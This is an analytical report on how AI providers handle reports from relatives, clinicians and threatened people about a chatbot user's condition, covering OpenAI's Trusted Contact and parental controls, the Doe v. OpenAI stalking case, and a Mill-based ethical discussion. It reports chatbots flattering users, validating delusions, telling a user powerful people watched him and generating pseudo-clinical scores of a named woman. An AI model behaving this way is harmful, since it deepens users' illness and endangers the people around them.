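# Reports from relatives and clinicians about an AI user's condition

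## The question, and what AI companies offer now

A third-party report is information about a user's condition or conduct that someone other than the user sends to an AI provider or to a model. The provider is the company that runs the AI service and controls the user's account, and the model is the AI system that talks with the user. Relatives, clinicians and people whom a user threatens sometimes have information that the provider and the model lack. People disagree about whether anyone should accept reports from them, what a provider may do with a report, and what it owes to people who never signed up for its service.

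In 2025, a relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, became convinced that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was sentient. The relative spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily. Brisson looked for help and found very little, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He knew that his relative had lost touch with reality and, later, that the relative was in hospital. Both facts would matter to anyone deciding how a chatbot should go on talking with the relative.

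A provider's records show only some of what a family sees. Chad Nicholls of Ohio, whom CBS News interviewed for *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, spent six months building a therapy chatbot after ChatGPT told him that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He stayed up until two in the morning, got up at six and withdrew from his family. OpenAI could in principle have worked out his hours from its logs, but not his withdrawal, which happened at home.

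An AI company can also hold information that relatives lack. In the autumn of 2024, Laura Reiley saw that her 29-year-old daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, was anxious and sleeping badly. Reiley and her husband put it down to job hunting. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her parents, her therapist and her best friend. She later died by suicide. Her parents received no alert from the company, and a report from them would probably have contained little, because they had an innocent explanation for what they saw.

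### Senders, recipients and direction

A worried relative, friend or partner has often known the user for years but usually has no training in judging what they see. A clinician has that training and perhaps a diagnosis, but owes the patient confidentiality. Someone the user threatens may know little about the user's mental state but a great deal about their conduct. The lawsuit Doe v. OpenAI, for example, concerns a report from a stalking victim. These senders also want different things. A relative may want the chatbot to stop encouraging a belief but remain kind to the user. A threatened person wants protection and may reasonably not care how the chatbot treats the user.

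This report uses some terms from medicine and law. Collateral information is what relatives and others tell clinicians about a patient. A duty to protect is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect someone from a dangerous person in one's care. Mental capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A guardian (called a conservator or deputy in some places) is a person whom a court has empowered to decide for an adult who lacks that capacity. A chosen delegate is a person whom the user, while well, has authorised to report or decide for them later.

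A malicious report is one that the sender knows is false, or sends to harm or control the user, so an abusive partner's report can be malicious even if every statement in it is true. One partial defence is a graded response, which requires stronger evidence for stronger action on an account.

A report can reach the provider's staff, who can look into an account, restrict it, close it or call the police. It can also reach the model in the conversation, for example if a mother types into her son's open session or a user pastes in a letter from a psychiatrist. The model can change its replies at once, but it cannot easily check who is typing or whether the letter is real.

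A third-party report gives the provider information about a user, while an alert sends information from the provider to somebody in the user's life. Most of the relevant features that AI companies have built send information out, so a family may hear from the company but have no way to report to it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The most developed feature of this kind for adults is OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which the company began to roll out in May 2026. A trusted contact is a person whom the user has named in advance as the one to alert in a crisis. (Banks use the phrase as well, for a similar role.)

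The user has to start the process. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account names one other adult in the settings and supplies an email address and preferably a phone number. Accounts that companies and universities buy for their members do not have the feature. OpenAI then invites the named person, who has one week to accept and does not need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or do not respond in time, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose somebody else. Either person can end the arrangement later.

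Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger. When they flag a conversation for review, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact. OpenAI states that no reviewer receives the conversation and no alert goes out without this notice. ChatGPT also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests some opening lines, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and the company aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message includes no transcript or details of the chat.

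This design is careful but narrow in scope. The user chooses the contact, is warned beforehand that an alert may be sent, and keeps the content of the chats private, and a person reviews the case before OpenAI sends anything. At launch OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm. Its help page now describes it as talk of suicide, though the detector itself may not have changed. Neither description covers delusions, mania or threats against other people. If the feature had existed in 2025, Brisson's relative could have named Brisson as a contact, but OpenAI would have had no reason to alert him unless the relative had talked about suicide.

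The feature also does nothing for a user who has not set it up. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), an NPR producer who had never used ChatGPT opened an account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user who types about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption was good, but gave no figure. One new account is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats new users, but the reporter, her editor and several other users they checked with had never received a prompt about the feature either.

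How much this matters depends on who would sign up. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention charity, held focus groups with people who have struggled with suicidal thoughts, and they liked the idea of naming someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never confided in anyone. She told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and that a chatbot's nudge may not overcome that belief. Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone close to her, seems closer to the people Lockman described.

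In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI advises a contact who receives an alert to listen, ask plainly about suicide, help the person reach a helpline or a professional, and call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. If the contact cannot reach the person, OpenAI suggests trying another way, or another trusted person. This advice is sensible, but on neither of its two help pages does OpenAI describe a way for the contact to report back what they learn. The contact might find out that the user has been in a psychiatric ward since Tuesday, was drafting a scene for a play, or has stopped taking medication and talks to ChatGPT all night. OpenAI does invite feedback about the feature through a support chat bubble, but that is for comments on the product. So the one outsider the user has expressly chosen to trust has no described way to correct a false alarm, or to warn that things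 are worse than the reviewers thought.

### Parental controls

Parents of teenagers get rather more. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent or guardian can link their account to the teenager's, with the teenager's agreement, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off features such as voice. OpenAI alerts the parent when reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or behaviour that may point to disordered eating, and when it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI added the alerts about violence in July 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing parental controls*. Parents cannot read the chats. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

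A linked parent can therefore change how the account works, which Trusted Contact does not let anyone do. But the controls consist only of settings and alerts, with no form for reporting that a daughter has stopped eating or that a son has just come home from hospital. A parent with questions about an alert can contact OpenAI's support desk. The alerts can also fail, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures for the Los Angeles Times.

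When OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older, the link between the accounts ends, the alerts stop, and the user takes full control of the settings. After that, a parent gets alerts only if the user names them as a trusted contact, and those alerts cover only suicide.

### Forms for reporting content

OpenAI accepts reports from outsiders about content through *Report Content*, a web form for possible policy violations and illegal material. The form has a space for links to the content, and anyone who submits it attests that the information is truthful and given in good faith. OpenAI keeps the report confidential between itself and the sender, and notifies the owner of the content if it acts. Within its products, OpenAI also lets people report chatbot replies, shared conversations, advertisements, forum posts and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT).

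This scheme does not suit a worried relative well. Believing that a chatbot is sentient breaks no rule, and the relative usually has no link to give because the conversations are private. A successful report would lead to an enforcement measure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing, and the restriction or termination of accounts. Those are penalties for misconduct, and a sister who writes in because her brother is ill is not asking OpenAI to punish him. She might also hesitate because the company warns that it may act against people who send manifestly unfounded notices.

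A threatened person has a better case, since OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services for threats and harassment. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that begins when the company's own software flags an account. Trained staff then examine the account in context, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. The document does not explain how a warning from the person at risk would enter this process, or whether it would count as evidence.

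In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, it received one answer in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering. The test was small and is more than a year old, it concerned the chatbot's output rather than a user's condition, and staff may have read reports that they never answered. The result is still discouraging for anyone who would send families to the same form. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* is also discouraging, because it portrays a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material they already have.

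### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, offers similar routes. *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* lists a button and a form for objectionable content in shared conversations, a form for Claude's own output, and an email address for safety problems with Anthropic's models. Anthropic asks people who write to that address for enough detail to let staff reproduce the problem. That is a fair request for reports of a faulty model, but someone reporting a brother's delusion could not meet it. *Online Safety Contacts* gives addresses for government authorities and for users. *Safeguards*, a collection of 18 help articles, includes one on crisis helplines and one on requests from law enforcement, but no title mentions relatives or clinicians.

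Google's published measures are aimed at the user in the conversation. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel that Google's chatbot Gemini displays when a conversation suggests a suicide or self-harm crisis. The panel lets the user call, text or chat with a helpline in one touch, and it stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google has also trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs, and is giving $30 million to crisis helplines over three years. The training is directly relevant to cases like that of Brisson's relative, but it works only if Gemini can detect a false belief from the conversation alone, and Jones Bell and Richardson mention no way for a family to help it do so.

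Character.AI, a platform on which people talk with invented characters, is being sold. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and a court sale hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026. Adult users' accounts and chat histories are to move to the buyer, but those of users under 18 are not. A relative who writes to Character.AI in December may need an answer from the buyer in January.

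As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes on these pages a dedicated way for relatives or clinicians to report an adult user's condition, and Google describes none in its account of its mental health work. OpenAI says it takes advice on its safety features from a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, but it describes no way for a user's own psychiatrist to give it information about that user. A relative or doctor can write to a general support address, and someone there may read the message with care, but the sender cannot learn from these pages who would assess it, what they could do, or whether the user would find out.

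### Where relatives go instead

Families have meanwhile turned to one another. After his relative's breakdown, Brisson began collecting similar stories through the forum site Reddit and an online questionnaire. He also helped found the Human Line Project, which runs support groups on the chat platform Discord. NPR put the membership at around 200 in August 2026, and CBS News counted more than 300 across two groups, one for people who have had delusions and one for friends and loved ones. Brisson has heard from more than 400 people. Of the first ten or so who answered him, six described a death or a hospitalisation, though he had asked for such stories, so the proportion can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

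The relatives in the group know the sort of thing that a third-party report would contain. One co-founder, who goes by Dex, watched his wife come to believe that she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and their marriage ended. Another member, whom NPR calls Marie, has a mother who has grown close to a chatbot. Marie values the group partly because she no longer has to wonder whether her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it. The moderators say the group does not replace professional therapy. It gives relatives company and advice, and sometimes a better understanding of what the user found absorbing, but it has no control over anyone's account.

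## A stalking victim's report to OpenAI

On 13 November 2025 a woman in San Francisco wrote to OpenAI to report that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. Five months later she sued the company under the pseudonym Jane Doe. Her case, Doe v. OpenAI, is unusually well documented because she filed both her email and the company's reply with the court. But most of the account comes from her. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) contains allegations rather than findings, and she had no access to the user's chat logs when she sued. She relied on the ChatGPT-written reports he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, the emails to OpenAI that he copied her on, and the changes she saw in him.

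### The deactivation and the reinstatement

The user, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe alleges that GPT-4o, the model he was using in ChatGPT, praised his discovery and told him that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025 she urged him to get an outside opinion. Because she knew he trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted her, she wrote a prompt for him to paste in, asking for an objective analysis of one of his own emails and of any signs of disturbed thinking. In a reply included as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), he told her that he had already modified and used an earlier version of the prompt, and that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity". Because Doe relied on the user to pass her prompt to the model, he controlled what it read.

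On 28 August OpenAI deactivated his account, citing "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI refused the same day after a review that he said took 33 minutes. It also told him that it would consider no more requests. The next day it apologised, said that it had deactivated the account incorrectly, and restored his access. In a later email he thanked the company for restoring it "after my second appeal", so OpenAI seems to have considered another request.

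The reinstatement may have been a reasonable decision about weapons, though Doe presents it as an obvious blunder. The user suspected that ChatGPT's use of the word "aerosolized" in his work on breathing had set off the flag, and a reviewer who found only breathing exercises would have been right to overrule it. Doe alleges that the reviewer was looking at an account with conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she took those titles from a screenshot that the user sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the reinstatement, and it does not show that either conversation existed in August. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the second title refers to the user's theory that mothers' sleep apnea deprives fetuses of oxygen, though he calls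 this guesswork. Nobody has offered a similar explanation for the "violence list".

OpenAI's response to the emails that the user sent over the following days is harder to excuse. His account had been restored without his paid subscription, and when he complained to the company's Trust and Safety address, he included a link to a ChatGPT-written "behavioral score report" on Doe that gave her full name. OpenAI replied from that address, but under the signature of OpenAI Support, advising him to check that he was logged in to the right account and asking for a screen recording. He wrote back that this was "a matter of life or death", begged for a phone call, and explained that he was writing about 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. By early September, the user himself had given OpenAI signs that he was unwell and preoccupied with a particular woman.

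### What Doe reported, and what OpenAI could have checked

On 13 November he emailed OpenAI again, under the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", claiming to expose a century of deception in the medical literature on breathing. He blind-copied Doe, who forwarded the message to OpenAI with a report of her own. In her complaint she lists two recipients, OpenAI's Trust and Safety and support addresses. The email itself also shows a third OpenAI address and copies to contacts at the FBI and the San Francisco police.

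Doe gave the user's name and email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had spent seven months using ChatGPT to humiliate her. Her main example was a psychological score for her, 31.2 out of 120, which he had sent to her family, friends, managers and business associates and to his own relatives. She said ChatGPT let him produce far more of this material than he could have written alone, and that its authoritative-looking documents validated his "severe, reality-distorting beliefs" and made him more extreme and less predictable. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data, and she offered to talk immediately and supply more documents.

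Staff could have checked much of this themselves. They could have found the account from the name and email address. A search there for her name should have turned up the scoring reports, if he had made them with that account and not deleted them. The company's correspondence included the link he had sent in August. The forwarded message was also some evidence of her identity, since OpenAI had received the same email from the user and could see that she had a copy.

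The account's history would have shown the deactivation, the refused appeal and the reversal. Doe knew about these from messages he had copied to her, but she did not mention them in her email. She may have assumed that OpenAI would check the account's history.

OpenAI could not have confirmed other parts of her report from the chats alone, such as how the relationship had ended or whether the user had really sent the reports to her managers. A reviewer could have asked Doe for the emails, or asked the police officer she had copied. Nobody at OpenAI could have diagnosed the user either, but arguably nobody needed to. According to Doe, the company's usage policies prohibited harassment and classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Giving a named woman a numerical score for integrity looks like a breach of the rule against classification, whether or not the user was delusional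 or a stalker.

Her report described harassment, humiliation and anxiety attacks, but no threats of violence. The explicit threats described in her complaint came after the report. If OpenAI's reviewers were looking only for imminent danger to life, they could have read her email carefully and still put it in a slower queue.

### The reply and the months after it

OpenAI Support replied the next afternoon, copying the police officer. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that the company was carefully reviewing the information but could not discuss enforcement against a particular user "for privacy reasons". Doe alleges in her complaint that OpenAI promised to take "appropriate action", but the email promised this only if the company identified a violation of its policies. Support invited her to send further documents in the same thread and ended the email with a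 first name.

Doe alleges that she heard nothing more, but this is weak evidence of inaction because OpenAI had told her that it would not report back on enforcement. The user's continued access to ChatGPT is better evidence. Doe inferred it from the messages she kept receiving, and her lawyers later asserted that the account was active and unrestricted until they demanded action in April. A reviewer may still have looked at her report and decided to leave the account alone, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether that happened.

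Two days after her report, the user left Doe a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. On 30 December he left another, saying he was checking whether she was alive, and on 31 December he warned her that she did not have much time to walk away "with your legs intact". Later that day he sent her and her family a message in Base64, a way of encoding data as plain text, with instructions to have an AI decode it. In it he said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode it. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" She does not describe sending OpenAI a second message during these weeks. She obtained an emergency protective order at some point.

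Police arrested him later in January, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him there from jail. On 8 April the court ordered his release. The charges were dismissed, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

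A ban in November might not have prevented any of this. He made most of the threats by phone, and many free tools can encode Base64. Two days without his full account in August had left him pleading for help, so a sudden permanent ban could have worsened his condition or led him to blame Doe. The pseudo-clinical reports are a stronger reason to restrict the account, because he produced many of them with ChatGPT and used them to discredit her with people she knew.

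### The lawsuit and OpenAI's account

Doe sued on 9 April. She accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unfair business practices and negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Whether a provider has a duty to protect someone who is not its user is a separate question. Doe wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to escalate credible reports of stalking promptly and barring it from reversing safety flags without a documented review.

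OpenAI has said little publicly. A spokesperson told reporters that the company was reviewing Doe's filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress, with help from mental health clinicians. OpenAI says the suspension came on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. Doe describes a slightly different sequence. She says her lawyers contacted OpenAI's on 8 April, and that OpenAI's lawyers agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" on 9 April, after learning of her planned court application.

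The words "first informed" matter more than the one-day difference, because OpenAI Support had acknowledged Doe's report nearly five months earlier. The claim could be accurate if "the situation" meant the user's release from custody, or if nobody with authority over the account had ever received her email. In the second case, OpenAI would be admitting a problem with how it handles reports.

### The restraining order of 13 April

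A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. In California the judge weighs both how likely the plaintiff is to win and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so granting one does not establish that the allegations are true. Doe asked the court to make OpenAI cut the user off from its products, make sure he had not opened new accounts, tell her if he tried to regain access, warn the police and any other potential victims if it had reason to think him a threat, and preserve and hand over his chat logs.

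Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Bloomberg Government mentions no order to warn anyone. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the main effect of ordering the suspension was to stop the company from restoring it, as it had in August. The logs would give Doe's side the evidence it had lacked, but handing them over was a serious intrusion on the user's privacy. He was mentally ill and had no part in the proceedings, and Doe's lawyers would now read months of his conversations with the chatbot.

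The outcome of the 6 May hearing does not appear to have been widely reported, so it is unclear whether a judge extended the suspension.

### The absent user's right to speak

Volokh objects that the order restricted the speech of a user who was not a party to Doe's lawsuit and so could not defend his own rights. He accepts that OpenAI, as a private company, may cut off a user whenever it likes. But a court is part of the government, and the First Amendment limits how the government may restrict speech, even through a private company. People use ChatGPT to create speech, so an order to lock someone out affects what that person can write. Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to close someone's Gmail account because the person had misused it for crime. In an earlier post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), he pointed out that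 Doe's lawyers had not discussed the First Amendment issue. They had argued that a suspension would not burden OpenAI, but had not addressed the burden on the user.

OpenAI did raise the issue at the hearing, according to notes by Volokh's research assistant. It relied on Packingham v. North Carolina, a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites open to children. OpenAI argued that a complete ban on using ChatGPT was similarly too broad because it would also stop someone from looking up ordinary information.

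The best reply is that the order was far narrower than the North Carolina law. That law applied to everyone on the register, whatever they had done online, and covered many of the main places where people talk to each other. Judge Kahn's order applied to one man and one company for about three weeks, and rested on evidence that he had used the company's product against a particular woman. He could still write, publish, search the web and use other chatbots. In Packingham, the Supreme Court also left room for narrower laws against conduct that often leads to a crime. The Volokh Conspiracy itself accepts that an emergency order of this kind might be justifiable, especially where a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell.

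In this case no court had found him guilty, though one had found him unfit for trial. OpenAI has defended absent users before. In a case over the disclosure of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI (2025) argued that the court had given too little weight to the privacy of users who were not parties. But here it was an imperfect stand-in for the man, because it had already suspended him and was defending itself against a claim that it should have done so sooner. The reply therefore seems good enough for a three-week emergency order but much weaker for a permanent one. Before issuing a permanent order, the court should at least notify him and let a lawyer speak for him. An order that stopped him only from generating material about Doe would also answer much of the Packingham argument, if OpenAI could enforce it.

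By Volokh's own account, OpenAI was free to restrict the user in November based on Doe's email, without going to court or raising a constitutional problem.

### Where the handling broke down

If Doe's allegations are true, intake worked best, since OpenAI answered her email in a little over a day. Routing seems to have worked less well, because she had written to Trust and Safety but general support replied. The reply included none of the questions an investigator would ask, such as whether she could send the reports or whether he had threatened her. OpenAI's answer about the login, on 31 August, suggests that support staff were also answering mail sent to the Trust and Safety address.

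The failure to link her report to the earlier flag was probably the most damaging. In August a reviewer apparently had to decide whether the user was making weapons, and cleared him. Support then dealt with a customer who could not reach his subscription, and in November with a complaint about harassment. Each looks manageable on its own. Someone who saw them together would have seen a man whom OpenAI had already banned once, whose emails were frantic, and whose former girlfriend was independently describing the same fixation that appeared in the report he had sent.

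It is not known whether anyone made a decision in November. If a reviewer did connect the available information and still left the account unrestricted, that judgement was at fault, and better routing would not have helped. In either case, OpenAI's follow-up failed. It could have told Doe that a named team had finished its review, or asked her after a few weeks whether anything had changed, without revealing the user's details. By the end of December she had voicemails threatening her with injury, and the only way OpenAI had given her to get in touch was to reply to a support thread that had been inactive for six weeks.

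## What is owed to people other than the user

OpenAI was free to restrict the account that Jane Doe complained about, but that does not mean it owed this to her or anyone else. Legal duties to third parties vary by country and profession. The broader moral question is what a provider owes to the people around its users, and what it owes to users who want to keep those people away.

Doe's case is relatively easy because she was reporting harm to herself. A harder, invented case is that of Daniel, who is 34 and has bipolar disorder. In the spring, when he was well, he told his chatbot to keep his family out of his affairs. In October he becomes manic: he has unusual energy and confidence, and hardly sleeps. He spends his nights working with the chatbot on a plan to sell his flat and buy a hotel. His sister Ruth writes to the provider that he stopped his medication three weeks ago, and that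 his last episode ended in hospital and debt. She wants the chatbot to stop praising the hotel plan, the provider to suspend his account until he recovers, and someone to tell her what he has been saying.

### Reasons to listen to Ruth

The simplest argument is that anyone who can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. Reading Ruth's letter requires little sacrifice from the provider and might help prevent serious harm, so the provider ought to read it. Even John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which is famous for opposing interference, argues that society may hold people answerable for failing to save a life, though only in clear and grave cases.

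The cost looks larger at scale. NPR calculated from OpenAI's figures that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If one in a hundred had a relative who wrote in, and each letter took 20 minutes to assess, OpenAI would need about 110 full-time staff. That is a real expense, but it would hardly ruin a company with 900 million users. The bigger weakness of the argument is that reading a letter prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and Daniel would suffer much of the harm from a bad decision. The argument therefore gives the provider a reason to read the letter but doesn't establish what the provider should do next.

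A provider may owe Ruth more than a bystander would, because its product may be making Daniel worse. People who contribute to a danger have a stronger duty to investigate it than people who only notice it. A carmaker, for example, should investigate complaints about its brakes. If a chatbot's praise might be encouraging a manic plan, its provider should likewise look into Ruth's claim.

The evidence that chatbots contribute is suggestive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. The study looked at ordinary quarrels and 2025 models, so its results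 show a tendency to agree rather than an effect on mania.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns, comes closer to Daniel's situation. In it, 54% reported a chatbot encouraging harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to others or reinforcing an ungrounded belief, including 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. Three quarters of the sample still found AI helpful often or very often, and people who are more unwell may prompt more harmful replies, or remember more of them. But a realistic possibility of harm is enough for the argument, and researchers take that possibility seriously enough to have built a benchmark for delusion-linked chatbot behaviour, *DelusionEval* (2026).

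Profit may strengthen the duty. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should be free to advise whatever others are free to do, but he left open whether this applies to those who profit from the advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He did accept that the state could require guarantees from drink sellers because they gain from excessive drinking. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that the business model of general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. If she is right, the comparison has some force, although each hour of use by someone like Daniel, on a flat subscription, also costs the provider money.

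The remaining argument for listening is that a provider normally hears from only one person, and judgements are less reliable when all the facts come from someone with a stake in the situation, so the provider should let others add to them. Cheng and colleagues gave models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. But the readers had reached their verdict from the same one-sided posts, so the models' main problem was that they agreed too readily. A model could correct much of that without a letter from anyone, for instance by asking Daniel what Ruth thinks of the hotel.

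Ruth can add facts that Daniel leaves out, such as the medication and the previous episode. Relatives can also disagree with a user in person, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes this as a buffer against flattering AI, though such AI may also weaken those relationships. But Ruth's view is partial too, and Daniel may have told the chatbot things at four in the morning that would change her mind. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who thought an on-screen interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought a human was involved.

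### Reasons to keep Ruth out

Adults generally have the final say over their money, their health and whom they spend time with. If the provider acts on Ruth's word, it gives her some control over Daniel's decisions. But the provider can read her letter without taking any decision away from him, so this concern doesn't justify ignoring it. The concern is a much stronger argument against suspending his account.

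People also need somewhere to talk that their families don't know about. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants why they had turned to AI rather than a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. Most participants were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so the chatbot gave them some privacy that their treatment did not.

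Participants also ranked six possible replies to a message about suicide. Those without suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly favoured replies that offered crisis resources or a human over replies that kept the conversation going, but participants with at least two markers of high risk had almost no preference on average. The people outsiders would most want to help are therefore less keen for a chatbot to refer them elsewhere.

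Privacy can also prevent people from getting help. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, told NPR that without the chatbot, friends, family or her daughter's therapist would probably have seen more of her daughter's distress. Nobody can know whether she is right. But a chatbot can keep what a user says private and still encourage the user to tell someone. In the same survey, suggestions to contact a friend or relative were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person, while suggestions to seek professional help made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Daniel's chatbot could help by asking whether he might ring Ruth.

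If users learn that relatives can write to the provider, some may stop confiding in the chatbot. Some evidence from medicine supports this worry. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found that between 40% and 47.5% of people in two online samples who had faced abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts had hidden at least one of them from a clinician. Embarrassment was the most common reason, and a confidentiality rule would not remove it. But in *Non-disclosing youth*, 26% of participants gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* did not know the state's reporting laws and held back from a university counsellor for fear of what the counsellor might do.

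Chatbot users have similar concerns. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various controls would affect them. The option to delete what they had said increased their willingness to open up the most, though many doubted that deletion would really work.

All of these people were worried about where their own words would go. A letter from Ruth reveals nothing that Daniel has typed, so the worry that users will confide less is a strong reason not to tell Ruth what he said, but a much weaker reason not to read what she wrote. It is still a reason, because a user who found that his chatbot had become more cautious at his sister's request might confide less in future. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

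### Interests, evidence and authority

Arguments about relatives often fail to separate three claims. The first is that relatives have interests of their own. Ruth may lose sleep, lend money she never gets back, or end up with Daniel living on her sofa. The second is that relatives can provide evidence about the user's interests, since Ruth knows how Daniel behaves when he is well and what happened last time. The third is that relatives have authority over the user, so the provider should do what Ruth asks because she asks.

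Somebody could accept that Ruth has interests and evidence but still deny that she has any authority. A creditor who has studied a man's accounts has a stake in how he spends his money and may understand his finances better than he does, but still cannot run his bank account without his agreement or a court order. To claim authority, Ruth would need a further premise, such as "whoever cares most and knows most should decide". That premise is too broad, because it would also let a shrewd and loving sister overrule Daniel's choice of girlfriend when he was well.

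Authority has to come from somewhere else. Daniel could grant it in advance, or a court could appoint a guardian if he lacked mental capacity, but Ruth's letter mentions neither.

Refusing to read the letter because Ruth has no authority is the opposite mistake. Her interests entitle her to a reply, and perhaps to help for herself. Her evidence deserves weight in proportion to its reliability, and her stake in the outcome is one reason to check it. Doe did not need authority over her former boyfriend either. OpenAI could have enforced its own rules based on her interest in being safe from him and her evidence about what he was doing.

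### What Mill and Feinberg would allow

Mill's harm principle is that society may compel an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. For his own good, others may only argue with him, persuade him or plead with him. Mill accepted that people who harm themselves can seriously hurt those close to them, but he thought this justified punishment only if they also broke a "distinct and assignable obligation", such as a duty to pay a debt or support a child. Ruth's worry does not meet that test, but spending money that Daniel owed to his children would, as would the harassment that Doe reported.

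Mill's main practical objection to the public interfering in purely personal conduct was that it would probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. People mistake their own preferences for other people's good, and Ruth may just think hotels are a stupid business.

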